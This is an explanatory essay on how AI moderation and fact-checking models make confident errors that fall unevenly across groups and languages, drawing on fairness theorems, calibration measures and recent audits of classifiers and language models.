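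The assumption that errors persist at the top of the scale is realistic. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on a representative sample of 540,000 tweets. Precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets, mostly because the classifiers misclassified offensive language as hate speech. No cut-off gave both high precision and a high true-positive rate. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, far below the base rates in the invented example, and high precision is hard to achieve when violations are so rare.

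### What the impossibility results rule out

The remaining fourfold difference is harder to remove, because several common definitions of fairness conflict when base rates differ. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups, meaning that the same share of those labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ and precision is equal, the two groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate unless every high-risk label is correct.

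If removals on the invented platform are 95% precise for both groups, bringing B's false-positive rate down to A's would mean catching only 9% of the violating posts about B, compared with 19% of those about A. The platform could instead satisfy equalized odds, with the same false-positive rate and the same catch rate for both groups, but then precision would have to be 97.6% for B and 95% for A. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be the best choice in some cases, and one way to do it is to set a separate cut-off for each group.

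Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They ask for three things:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Violating cases have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of harmless posts and *y* the average score of violating posts. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

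$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

For A this is 0.95*x* + 0.05*y* = 0.05, and for B it is 0.90*x* + 0.10*y* = 0.10. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction. If prediction is imperfect, the two groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if their base rates are equal. With the base rates here, if violating posts average 0.60 in both groups, harmless posts must average 0.021 for A and 0.044 for B.

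The theorem assumes the labels are correct, but it holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human moderators who assign probabilities. An approximate version also holds, in which scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a platform can often keep its scores calibrated and equalise just one kind of error, but only by making the scores worse for the group with the lower error rate. The method replaces a randomly chosen share of that group's scores with the group's base rate. To raise the average score of harmless posts about A from 0.021 to 0.044, the platform would have to replace the scores of 81% of the posts about A. Violating posts about A would then average 0.16, while those about B would still average 0.60. No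 platform is likely to want this. The method failed for COMPAS, and Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most useful change would be better data or features for Black defendants.

All three theorems describe what happens when precision or calibration is already equal across groups. They don't prevent a platform from making removals 95% precise for both A and B, so they don't justify the eightfold factor. They apply to the part of the gap that would remain once removals were equally precise for both groups.

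Some compromise between fairness criteria is possible. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibrated scores can sometimes coexist with equal error rates in the final decisions, because the two conditions apply at different stages. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that many models can meet several fairness criteria at once if small differences are acceptable. It suggests that a difference in false-positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be satisfactory, depending on the use. Those limits are too loose for moderation, because the 32-fold gap in the example is only 1.6 percentage points and would pass even the strictest of them.

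Better accuracy helps more reliably. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a score that is calibrated over the whole population but not necessarily within each group. They add up its miscalibration between groups and its differences in average score, with suitable weights, and show that

$$\text{total unfairness} = \text{mean squared error}\times\bigl(P(B\mid\text{violating})-P(B\mid\text{harmless})\bigr).$$

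The bracket is B's share of violating posts minus its share of harmless posts, about 0.08 in the example. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while a more accurate model reduces the total. But the total can be misleadingly small because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness tests can establish that a model is fair when the groups' data differ. For example, equal error rates at a few cut-offs do not guarantee equal error rates at others, so a platform that moves its cut-off needs a new audit.

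### Confident "harmless" verdicts

Overconfidence in low scores does the opposite harm, leaving attacks on a group online. Suppose the same platform leaves up every post scoring below 0.1 without review, and the model's average confidence in these "harmless" verdicts is 0.99 for both groups.

| | Posts about A | Posts about B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without review | 90,000 | 8,000 |
| Violating posts among them | 900 | 400 |
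| Share of cleared posts that violate | 1% | 5% |
| Share of all violating posts cleared | 18% | 40% |

The model is calibrated on A's cleared posts and overconfident by only 0.04 on B's, but the platform clears 40% of the attacks on B. If "harmless" verdicts about B were right 99% of the time, and the platform cleared the same share of B's harmless posts, it would clear only about 8% of the attacks on B, less than half the figure for A. The share would be lower for B because B has a higher base rate of attacks, so the 1% of cleared posts that were attacks would make up a smaller fraction of all attacks on B. Overconfidence here turns an advantage for B into a disadvantage.

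The same group can suffer from both errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that all of them missed hate expressed without slurs or other explicit terms, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also flagged too many harmless posts about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people. These errors don't necessarily offset each other, because the same person can have a harmless post removed and still see abuse that the service missed.

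Sending posts with mid-range scores to human moderators fixes neither problem. On the invented platform, 10,500 posts score between 0.1 and 0.9. Even if moderators reviewed all of them without a mistake, the 150 harmless posts about B would still be gone and the 400 attacks would still be up. All the remaining errors would be ones the model made confidently, so hiring more moderators for the same queue would not correct them.

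Moderation models can be most confident on the posts that need human judgement. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial moderation model and found that its confidence was almost unrelated to how much human raters disagreed. The model was often most confident on sarcastic or coded comments that had divided the raters, so reviewers who were sent only the posts it was unsure about would miss many of these comments.

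## Confident errors by group in hate-speech and toxicity moderation

On the invented platform, the moderation model made more mistakes about one group than about another. Real models can acquire this kind of bias from their training data. Words for minority groups often appear in abuse, so a model can learn to treat those words as evidence of abuse. This works often enough during training for the model to keep doing it, but it leads the model to mistake harmless posts by or about those groups for abuse.

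### Identity words as shortcuts

A model that treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse can make biased errors even if it is not overconfident. Suppose that 10% of training comments are abusive, and that the word appears in 3% of the abusive comments but only 0.3% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 comments, 30 abusive ones and 27 harmless ones contain the word, so a comment with the word has a 53% chance of being abusive, compared with 10% for comments in general. A model that went by the word alone and gave all 57 comments a score of 0.53 would be perfectly calibrated on them, but it would flag all 27 harmless ones.

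Overconfidence can make this worse. If gay users often write about their own lives on the platform, the word might appear in 3% of harmless posts too. Only 10% of the posts containing it would then be abusive, but the model would still score them at 0.53. The model might also count the same evidence twice. In the training data, the word multiplies the odds of abuse by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9. If a second word always appears with it and the model treats the two as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 100:9, or 92%, although the true chance is still 53%. Language models combine words in more complicated ways, but either mistake would raise confidence mainly on posts that mention certain groups, which is some reason to expect overconfidence to differ by group.

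Researchers found the shortcut well before platforms used large language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments in its training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem with dialect. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. More recently, *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by adding explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to the text.

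An identity word may cause false alarms in language models only when it appears with a charged topic. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on three datasets of implicit hate speech, which is hostile but contains no openly hateful words. Two of the models, LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, flagged many harmless statements in two of the datasets. Harmless items there often mentioned both a group and a charged topic, as in the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". In the third dataset, ToxiGen, harmless items usually had only one of the two, and most of the over-flagging disappeared.

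Hu's tests of other models fit this explanation less well. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of ToxiGen's harmless statements and Mistral-7B flagged 61%, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 1%. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so we can't tell which explains the contrast. But the risk that a harmless statement about a minority group will be flagged can depend heavily on which model moderates it.

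### Seven systems and 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much the choice of moderation system matters. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, positive or neutral phrase. Most of the hateful sentences also included a call to action, ranging from mild hostility to explicit incitement. They used the same 7,668 hateful sentences for every group.

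Seven systems scored the sentences: OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The general-purpose models are now several generations old, so the exact scores matter less than the ways the systems disagreed.

| Target of the same hateful sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
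|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.417 | 0.943 |
| Christians | 0.588 | 0.970 |
| Asian people | 0.627 | 0.999 |
| Black people, named by the most severe slur | 0.810 | 1.000 |

The systems agreed most about sentences containing severe slurs. Averaged across systems, hate based on sexual orientation scored 0.82, while hate against interest groups such as animal-rights activists scored 0.50. Many platforms protect sexual orientation but not hobbies or causes, so that difference may reflect common rules. The disagreement about Asian people is harder to defend by pointing to those rules.

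The systems disagree partly because they use their scales differently. Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943 and scored nearly every group higher than the other systems did. A platform could allow for this by setting a higher cut-off. Adjusting for the general-purpose models would be harder, because the score at which they switched from "not hate speech" to "hate speech" varied by group. Fasching and Lelkes asked these models for both a score and a label, and fitted a curve relating the two for each group. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A sentence scoring 0.5 would probably be labeled hate speech in the first case but not in the second.

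Mistral's and OpenAI's moderation services each seem to use a single cut-off for all groups, about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI. But both give the same sentence different scores depending on which group it is about, so an auditor who looked only for unequal cut-offs would miss the unequal treatment.

Positive sentences show more directly what the systems respond to. Those without slurs averaged below 0.02 in most systems and around 0.1 in Mistral's moderation service and Perspective API. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral and Google rely heavily on the group's name and OpenAI on the sentiment of the sentence. I would not count these Mistral scores as clear errors, because a platform may well want to remove praise for the Klan.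 Perspective's average of 0.60 for positive sentences about "stupid people" looks more like an error caused by relying on the group's name.

When the positive sentences used slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither set of scores can be right for every writer, because members of the group may have reclaimed the slur and others may be using praise as a cover for abuse.

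These results show large differences between systems but can't establish overconfidence. A score of 0.6 from a general-purpose model might mean "60% likely to be hateful" or "moderately hateful", and only the first is a confidence that can be checked for calibration.

### The same sentence about different groups

When a model is tested on ordinary posts, its error rate for a group may reflect the kinds of posts that mention the group as well as how the model treats the group. Wang and Song avoided this by using the same sentence templates for all seven groups. For each template, they scored a group 1 if the model got the version about that group wrong and 0 if not, then subtracted the share of the other six versions the model got wrong. If a model missed the hateful sentence about women and three of the other six, the template added 1 − 3/6, or 0.5, to the total for women. The average over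 325 hateful templates is the group's excess miss rate, and the average over 96 harmless ones is its excess false-positive rate.

All four models did well by the usual standard of balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the group changed the answer | Excess misses for women, percentage points |
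|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Balanced accuracy did not predict the gap. MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap, while DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap. Hy4 missed about 10% of hateful statements about women, compared with 1–2% of those about the other groups. Classifiers had the same weakness in 2021, and some newer, more capable models still have it.

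The models also had to explain each answer, and their explanations differed by group. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song searched the explanations for phrases of each kind. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version. In 22 of those, the explanation for the miss treated the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while an explanation for another group mentioned its protected status. DeepSeek showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

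Hy4 treated "women like you" as an insult to one person but did not treat "trans people like you" that way, so it was using a different standard for women. The first reading is reasonable on its own, but the contrast rules it out as a simple defence of the models. This holds even if the contrast describes only the answers, since a model's explanation need not describe the process that produced them.

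The shortcut might explain part of this. "Women" is very common in harmless text, so it is probably weaker evidence of hate than "trans people" or "Muslims". In ambiguous sentences, the rarer term could lead the model to flag the sentence as hateful. But if this were the full explanation, harmless sentences about the other groups should be falsely flagged much more often than harmless sentences about women, and Wang and Song mostly did not find this.

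Adding to the prompt the benchmark's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, did not solve the problem. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed. The drops for Hy4 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true improvement of up to about four points for each.

The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it did not mention. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because it let through 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. A platform that writes a more explicit rule may therefore weaken protection for any group it leaves out.

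The gaps in false positives shrank when only the identity word varied. GLM, for example, flagged 10.4% of all harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With otherwise identical sentences, its false-positive rate was 3.6 points higher for statements about Black people, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. In the full set, eight of its 13 false flags on statements about Black people were on reclaimed slurs.

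This result shows that the name of a group alone causes few false flags in these models. It doesn't show that the groups face equal risks on a real platform, because people use reclaimed slurs there, and holding the sentence fixed removes this kind of language, which causes many of the false flags. The control helps researchers look for the cause of the errors, but the uncontrolled figure is probably closer to what people experience when their posts keep disappearing.

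### Confidence follows the direction of the errors

Models tend to be overconfident about harmless posts when they flag too much and about harmful posts when they flag too little. Hu used token probabilities to calculate the ECE separately for harmless and harmful posts. The last two columns give the errors on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups.

| Model | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items | ToxiGen false-positive rate | ToxiGen false-negative rate |
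|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.26 | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1% | 72% |

The choice of model can help a group in one respect and harm it in another. OLMo would seldom remove a harmless post about a minority, but it cleared the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Gemma would be better for people with disabilities in that case, and either Gemma or OLMo would be better than Llama for gay people writing about coming out.

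ToxiGen also gives a rough check of whether models are worse calibrated on statements about minorities than on other content. Llama's ECE was 0.41 on ToxiGen and averaged 0.37 across all seven benchmarks, while Mistral's was 0.23 and averaged 0.20. For the other four models, the difference was less than 0.02 in either direction. This is mild evidence against the idea that identity words make overconfidence much worse. But the other benchmarks contain quite different material, including requests to chatbots and moral dilemmas. Hu also did not break the results down by group, so a model could be well calibrated on statements about Jewish people and badly calibrated on those about Muslims without this comparison showing it.

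The rescaling that lowered calibration error in Hu's tests is called temperature scaling. It shrinks every score towards 0.5 by taking the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to "flag" and dividing it by a number *T*, the temperature:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell/T}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best value of *T* for Mistral-7B, fitted on half of the items and tested on the rest, was 5.7. This correction lowers the score of a flag at 0.97 to 0.65, because dividing its log odds of 3.48 by 5.7 gives 0.61. A post keeps a score above 0.9 only if Mistral's original score was above 0.999996.

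The correction reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.20 to 0.04 and Llama's from 0.37 to 0.12. It divides the log odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so the labels stayed the same. The order of the posts by confidence also stays the same. If a harmless post about coming out ranks above a real threat before the correction, it will still rank above it afterwards.

A single temperature can also leave an imbalance that the overall average hides. Llama was right on 92% of harmful items and 15% of harmless ones, or about 54% overall. If a correction gave it an average confidence of 0.54 on both kinds, it would look calibrated overall but be underconfident by 0.38 on harmful items and overconfident by 0.39 on harmless ones. It would still be overconfident about a group whose posts are mostly harmless.

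To change which errors a model makes, the developer has to change the model or its instructions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason before it answers, flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones over all the benchmarks, while the original flagged 85% and missed 8%. The four models built for moderation that Hu tested also flagged fewer harmless items, between 4% and 19% on the six benchmarks suited to them, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, so a platform that switched to either of them would avoid many wrongful removals but miss more attacks.

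Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with heavy safety training to "uncensored" models with very little. The safety-trained models classified hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1% by a strict measure) and were swayed less when asked to adopt a political persona. Both kinds performed unequally across the targeted groups and were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. Safety training may therefore improve accuracy without solving either problem, although Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution that they compared models as deployed and did not isolate the effect of the training.

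### Does overconfidence itself differ by group?

A moderation model could be more overconfident about one group than others in two ways. It might have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on posts about that group, or it might be more confident in its mistakes about that group than in its mistakes about others. The first can easily happen without the second, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can still have a larger calibration gap for one group if it is wrong about that group more often.

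Real models come fairly close to that pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence stayed within a narrow range however hard the dataset was. They measured LLaMA-2-7b's confidence by the agreement among several answers, which was usually very high. The ECE was 0.17 on the hardest dataset, 0.10 on the next, and 0.03 on ToxiGen, where the model made few mistakes. Calibration improved mainly because accuracy did. If confidence varies just as little with the group a post mentions, calibration will be worse for groups whose posts are harder for the model, and the calibration gap will mostly reflect the accuracy gap.

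Small models also put most of their scores near 0 or 1. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had three of them judge political tweets in three languages while adopting four political personas. In 84% of cases, the probability of "offensive" was either above 0.95 or no higher than 0.05. The models leaned towards "offensive" for all the political groups and languages, and one of them, Gemma3-4B, gave that answer 74% of the time. Scores this extreme leave little room for confidence to vary by group, and a platform would gain little from raising its cut-off modestly.

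Wang and Song provide the most direct evidence on confidence in mistakes. They asked each model to state its confidence and found no systematic difference by target group in the average confidence of its errors. Sending low-confidence decisions to a reviewer would therefore not have caught Hy4's misses of hatred against women more often than its other mistakes.

I think this finding is informative but not conclusive. Wang and Song do not report the averages for each group, and models with balanced accuracy above 0.95 make few mistakes to average. MiniMax missed the version about women in only two of the templates where it caught another group's version. If a model made 15 mistakes about each of two groups, and its confidence in those mistakes had a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.04. The study could therefore easily miss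 a true difference of 0.05. The sentences were also short and artificial, and posts with dialect, irony or reclaimed words might still produce a difference.

The same study found severe overconfidence in one of the four models, MiniMax: 84% of its errors had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, MiniMax's confidence was higher for the right answer only 78% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek and 93% for GLM. A platform could use GLM's confidence to find many of GLM's mistakes, but this would work much less well for MiniMax.

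Some of those confident errors are errors only under the benchmark's rules. All four models gave the "wrong" answer on the same 26 items, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". The benchmark labels them non-hateful because they do not attack a protected group, but confidently flagging them would be correct on a platform that bans personal abuse. The share of MiniMax's clearly mistaken answers that it gave with high confidence may therefore be higher or lower than 84%.

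#### Evidence from annotators

Urbinati and colleagues looked for differences in confidence between groups of annotators rather than groups of targets. For each post, they used the Brier score to measure how badly the model's probabilities fitted one annotator's label, then subtracted the score for the majority label. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and the majority agrees, the score is 0.01 against the majority label and 0.81 against the label of an annotator who disagrees, so the difference is 0.80. The difference is zero for an annotator who agrees with the majority.

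They then measured how much each group's distribution of these differences diverged from the distribution for all annotators. For most of the 11 models, the divergence was smallest for men and largest for non-white annotators. They interpret this as greater uncertainty about content labelled by non-white people, and suggest that accuracy scores would not have revealed it.

The method gives weaker evidence about confidence than this interpretation suggests. Urbinati and colleagues sorted every difference into negative, zero or positive before comparing the groups. With two possible labels, the sign depends only on whether the annotator disagreed with the majority and which of them the model agreed with. A model that chose "hateful" at 0.51 would be treated the same as one that chose it at 0.99. The comparison therefore mostly measures which annotators the model agrees with when they disagree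 with the majority.

The pattern also differed between datasets. In the older one, SBIC, non-white men's labels differed more from the overall distribution than white men's did for all 11 models. In the newer one, CREHate, the reverse was true for ten of the 11. A small group's distribution also tends to differ more from the total because the group contributes less to it. The study gives good reason to ask whose judgement a model reflects, but I would not rely on it to show that models are more or less confident about a particular group.

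#### Evidence from gendered pronouns

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, report larger differences in calibration. They measured the probabilities that six open models assigned to "he" and "she" in sentences about people's occupations. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the version that human annotators judged stereotypical. Good calibration here means that the model's confidence matches how often it agrees with human stereotypes, so it is not evidence that the model is fair.

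On the WinoBias dataset, all six models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) when the annotators had chosen the female pronoun. Gemma-2-9B had the largest gap, with an ECE of 0.07 for male labels and 0.90 for female labels. On another dataset, GenderLex, only three of the six models had a higher ECE for female labels. Which gender has the higher ECE therefore depends on the sentences as well as the model.

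Which group looks worse calibrated also depends on how the researcher divides the answers. When Sabir and colleagues grouped Gemma's WinoBias answers by the pronoun the model had chosen, the ECE was 0.44 for "he" and 0.16 for "she", so calibration now looked worse for men. Both results make sense if the model nearly always chose "he" with high confidence. It would then be right whenever the annotators had chosen "he" and wrong whenever they had chosen "she", and its "he" answers would include nearly all its confident mistakes. Llama's figures for harmful and harmless posts in Hu's tests have the same explanation. Researchers who report that a model is "worse calibrated for women" need to state whether they grouped the answers by the model's choice or by the answer key.

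In another test, on sentences about LGBTQ people, the ECE was much higher for "trans" than for "gay" in five of the six models. Each sentence ended with the identity word, as in "everyone hates Wren because they are [term]". Some of the difference could come from word frequency, because a language model's probability for a word partly reflects how common the word is, and "gay" is more common in most text than "trans" or "lesbian". The models were also predicting a word, rather than judging whether a post breaks a rule, so I would be cautious about applying the numbers to moderation.

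The study's attempt at recalibration is more relevant. The researchers fitted a correction on half of WinoBias and tested it on the other half. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.03, while its accuracy rose only from 52% to 55%. It became well calibrated by giving most answers a confidence near 50%, which was close to its accuracy. Sabir and colleagues state that such a correction does not remove bias. The other models' accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, but the study measured accuracy as agreement with stereotypes, so the correction made their answers more stereotypical.

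### How equal overconfidence does unequal harm

Suppose, then, that a model is equally confident in its mistakes about every group. It can still harm one group more. Let *e* be the model's error rate for a group, and let *s* be the share of those errors with enough confidence for the platform to act without review. If reviewers correct all the other errors, the share of posts that the platform handles wrongly is

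$$h = e \times s.$$

Suppose a model misses 10% of hateful posts about women and 1.5% of hateful posts about other groups, which is close to Hy4's performance, and also has MiniMax's confidence, so that *s* is 0.84 for all groups. No model that Wang and Song tested had both problems to this degree. The platform would wrongly clear 8.4% of the hateful posts about women and 1.3% of those about other groups, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. If *s* were 0.20 for all groups, it would wrongly clear 2.0% and 0.3%, a gap of 1.7 points.

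Women would face about 6.7 times the risk in both cases. The biased errors determine that ratio, and overconfidence determines how many of those errors reach users. Reducing overconfidence equally for all groups would prevent far more missed attacks on women than on anyone else, without changing the ratio. An auditor who reported only ratios would see no benefit, and one who reported only percentage points might think the bias itself had shrunk.

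A model can harm some groups more than others even when its error rate for each kind of post is the same for all groups. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, about 16%, with errors spread evenly across the groups. People probably reply more often to hatred aimed at themselves. Suppose such replies make up 10% of the harmless posts by Muslim users and 1% of those by other users, and the model wrongly flags 16% of these replies and 2% of all other harmless posts. It would then flag 3.4% of harmless posts by Muslim users and 2.1% of those by other users. If the model is confident in nearly all these flags, the platform will remove the posts without anyone noticing that the writers were objecting to the words they quoted.

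A test that changes only the identity word cannot detect this difference, because it gives every group the same mixture of posts. An auditor would need to sample posts that each group has written.

Even if a model is equally overconfident and has the same error rate for every group, members of groups that are attacked more often will also be exposed to more missed abuse. Suppose the model confidently clears 5% of hateful posts, whoever they target, and no reviewer checks them. A group that receives 2,000 attacks a month will see 100 of them stay up, while a group of the same size that receives 200 will see 10.

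## Confident errors in fact-checking

A fact-checking model can endorse a false claim or discredit a true one. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) call the corresponding mistakes by readers incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. Suppose a flood is approaching a town. Some people will take a longer way out if a model confirms a false rumour that the main bridge has collapsed, and some will stay if it dismisses a real evacuation order as fake.

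The second kind of error has already happened on X. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI program that wrote incorrect notes about a video of a "No Kings" protest. It later posted a correction saying that the video did come from 2025.

Moderation systems act when a model's confidence passes a cut-off, but readers of fact-checks often see the verdict directly and can judge the model's confidence only from the wording. "Probably false, but no local outlet has covered it" gives them a reason to keep looking that a flat "false" doesn't. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that people believed true headlines less after a model mislabelled them as false.

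### Firm verdicts from nine models

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give a firm verdict on a claim and how often that verdict is right. The study used 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or plainly false. Nine models judged the claims from memory, without searching the web.

Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users' questions ("Is this true?", "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?") in the language of the claim. The fourth was an instruction in English to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain. The researchers sorted the replies into "true", "false" and "other", which included refusals and hedged replies such as "likely true".

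They then calculated two figures:

$$\text{certainty rate} = \frac{\text{firm verdicts}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct firm verdicts}}{\text{firm verdicts}}.$$

The certainty rate is the same as coverage, the share of items that a model decides when it is allowed to abstain. Multiplying it by the model's error rate on firm verdicts gives the share of all claims on which the model is firmly wrong.

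| Model and prompt | Certainty rate | Selective accuracy | Right, per 100 claims | Wrong, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fact-checker prompt | 88% | about 60% | 53 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, fact-checker prompt | 38% | 89% | 34 | 4 |
| o1-preview, fact-checker prompt | 72% | 84% | 60 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B, Portuguese claims, user prompts | 82% | 63% | 52 | 30 |
| GPT-4, Portuguese claims, user prompts | 27% | 81% | 22 | 5 |

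Llama-2-7B, a small open model, gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o but also about eight times as many wrong ones. Llama would be the better choice only if the harm from a wrong verdict were less than about 60% of the benefit from a right one, which seems unlikely for a fact-checker. The reasoning model o1-preview beat Llama on both counts, but it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims at late-2024 prices, compared with less than $0.10 for Llama. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will use small models and get confident errors as a result.

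Llama's accuracy is even less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Of the 5,000 claims, 2,967 were false, so a program that called every claim false would have been right 59% of the time.

Fact-checkers' archives contain an even larger share of false claims. Before sampling, Qazi and colleagues had 137,393 claims with clear ratings, and 91% of them were false. A model trained on such an archive could learn to call any unfamiliar claim false with a confidence of 0.91, and it would be perfectly calibrated on the archive. But Wack and Warren found that when X's chatbot Grok gave a true or false verdict on posts that users had questioned, it judged 51% of them true. If roughly that share of the posts is true, the same model would be overconfident by about 0.4 on them, and all of its errors would be true posts labeled false.

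This is the same kind of shortcut as treating an identity word as a sign of abuse. But the nine models did not simply follow it, because they withheld a firm verdict more often on false claims than on true ones.

### Is a firm verdict the same as high confidence?

Qazi and colleagues treat the certainty rate as a measure of confidence and compare their results to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate their ability and more competent people underrate it. The comparison is fair for the small models. A reader would take an unqualified "false" to mean near-certainty, but Llama's unqualified verdicts were wrong about 40% of the time.

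The results don't show that the large models were underconfident. A perfectly calibrated model could have a confidence of 0.89 on 38 claims and 0.55 on another 62, and give a firm verdict only when its confidence is above 0.80. Its certainty rate would be 38% and its selective accuracy 89%, the same as GPT-4o's. The gap between the two figures depends on the model's threshold for giving a firm verdict, and a calibrated model can have any threshold.

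The certainty rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Mistral-7B gave a firm verdict on 40% of claims when the question was "Is this false?" and on 98% with the fact-checker prompt, even though that prompt asked for absolute certainty. Perhaps the prompt's fixed answer format pushed the model to choose. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 61% with "Is this true or false?" to 37% with the fact-checker prompt. The claims were the same each time, so a good part of the certainty rate reflects how a model follows instructions.

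All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the main set of claims ends in June 2023. The exact percentages probably don't describe current models.

### Languages and regions

The models gave far fewer firm verdicts on claims in some languages than in others. The table shows certainty rates calculated from the paper's counts, with the three user prompts combined.

| Language of claim | Eight models together | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B |
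|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67% | 57% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 58% | 41% | 82% |
| Spanish | 46% | 32% | 68% |
| Hindi | 30% | 30% | 45% |

Selective accuracy varied much less, and was at most 4.3 percentage points lower for Portuguese and Hindi than for English. The main disadvantage for a Hindi speaker was therefore getting no clear answer. The claims differed between languages, so their topics may explain part of the gap.

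Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South, which includes Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. Half the claims in each set were true. GPT-4o gave firm verdicts on 509 of the northern claims and 224 of the southern ones, while Llama-2-7B gave them on 958 and 872. For five models, including Llama-2-7B and o1-preview, selective accuracy was 6.2 to 12.1 percentage points lower on southern claims. GPT-4o's was 3.9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

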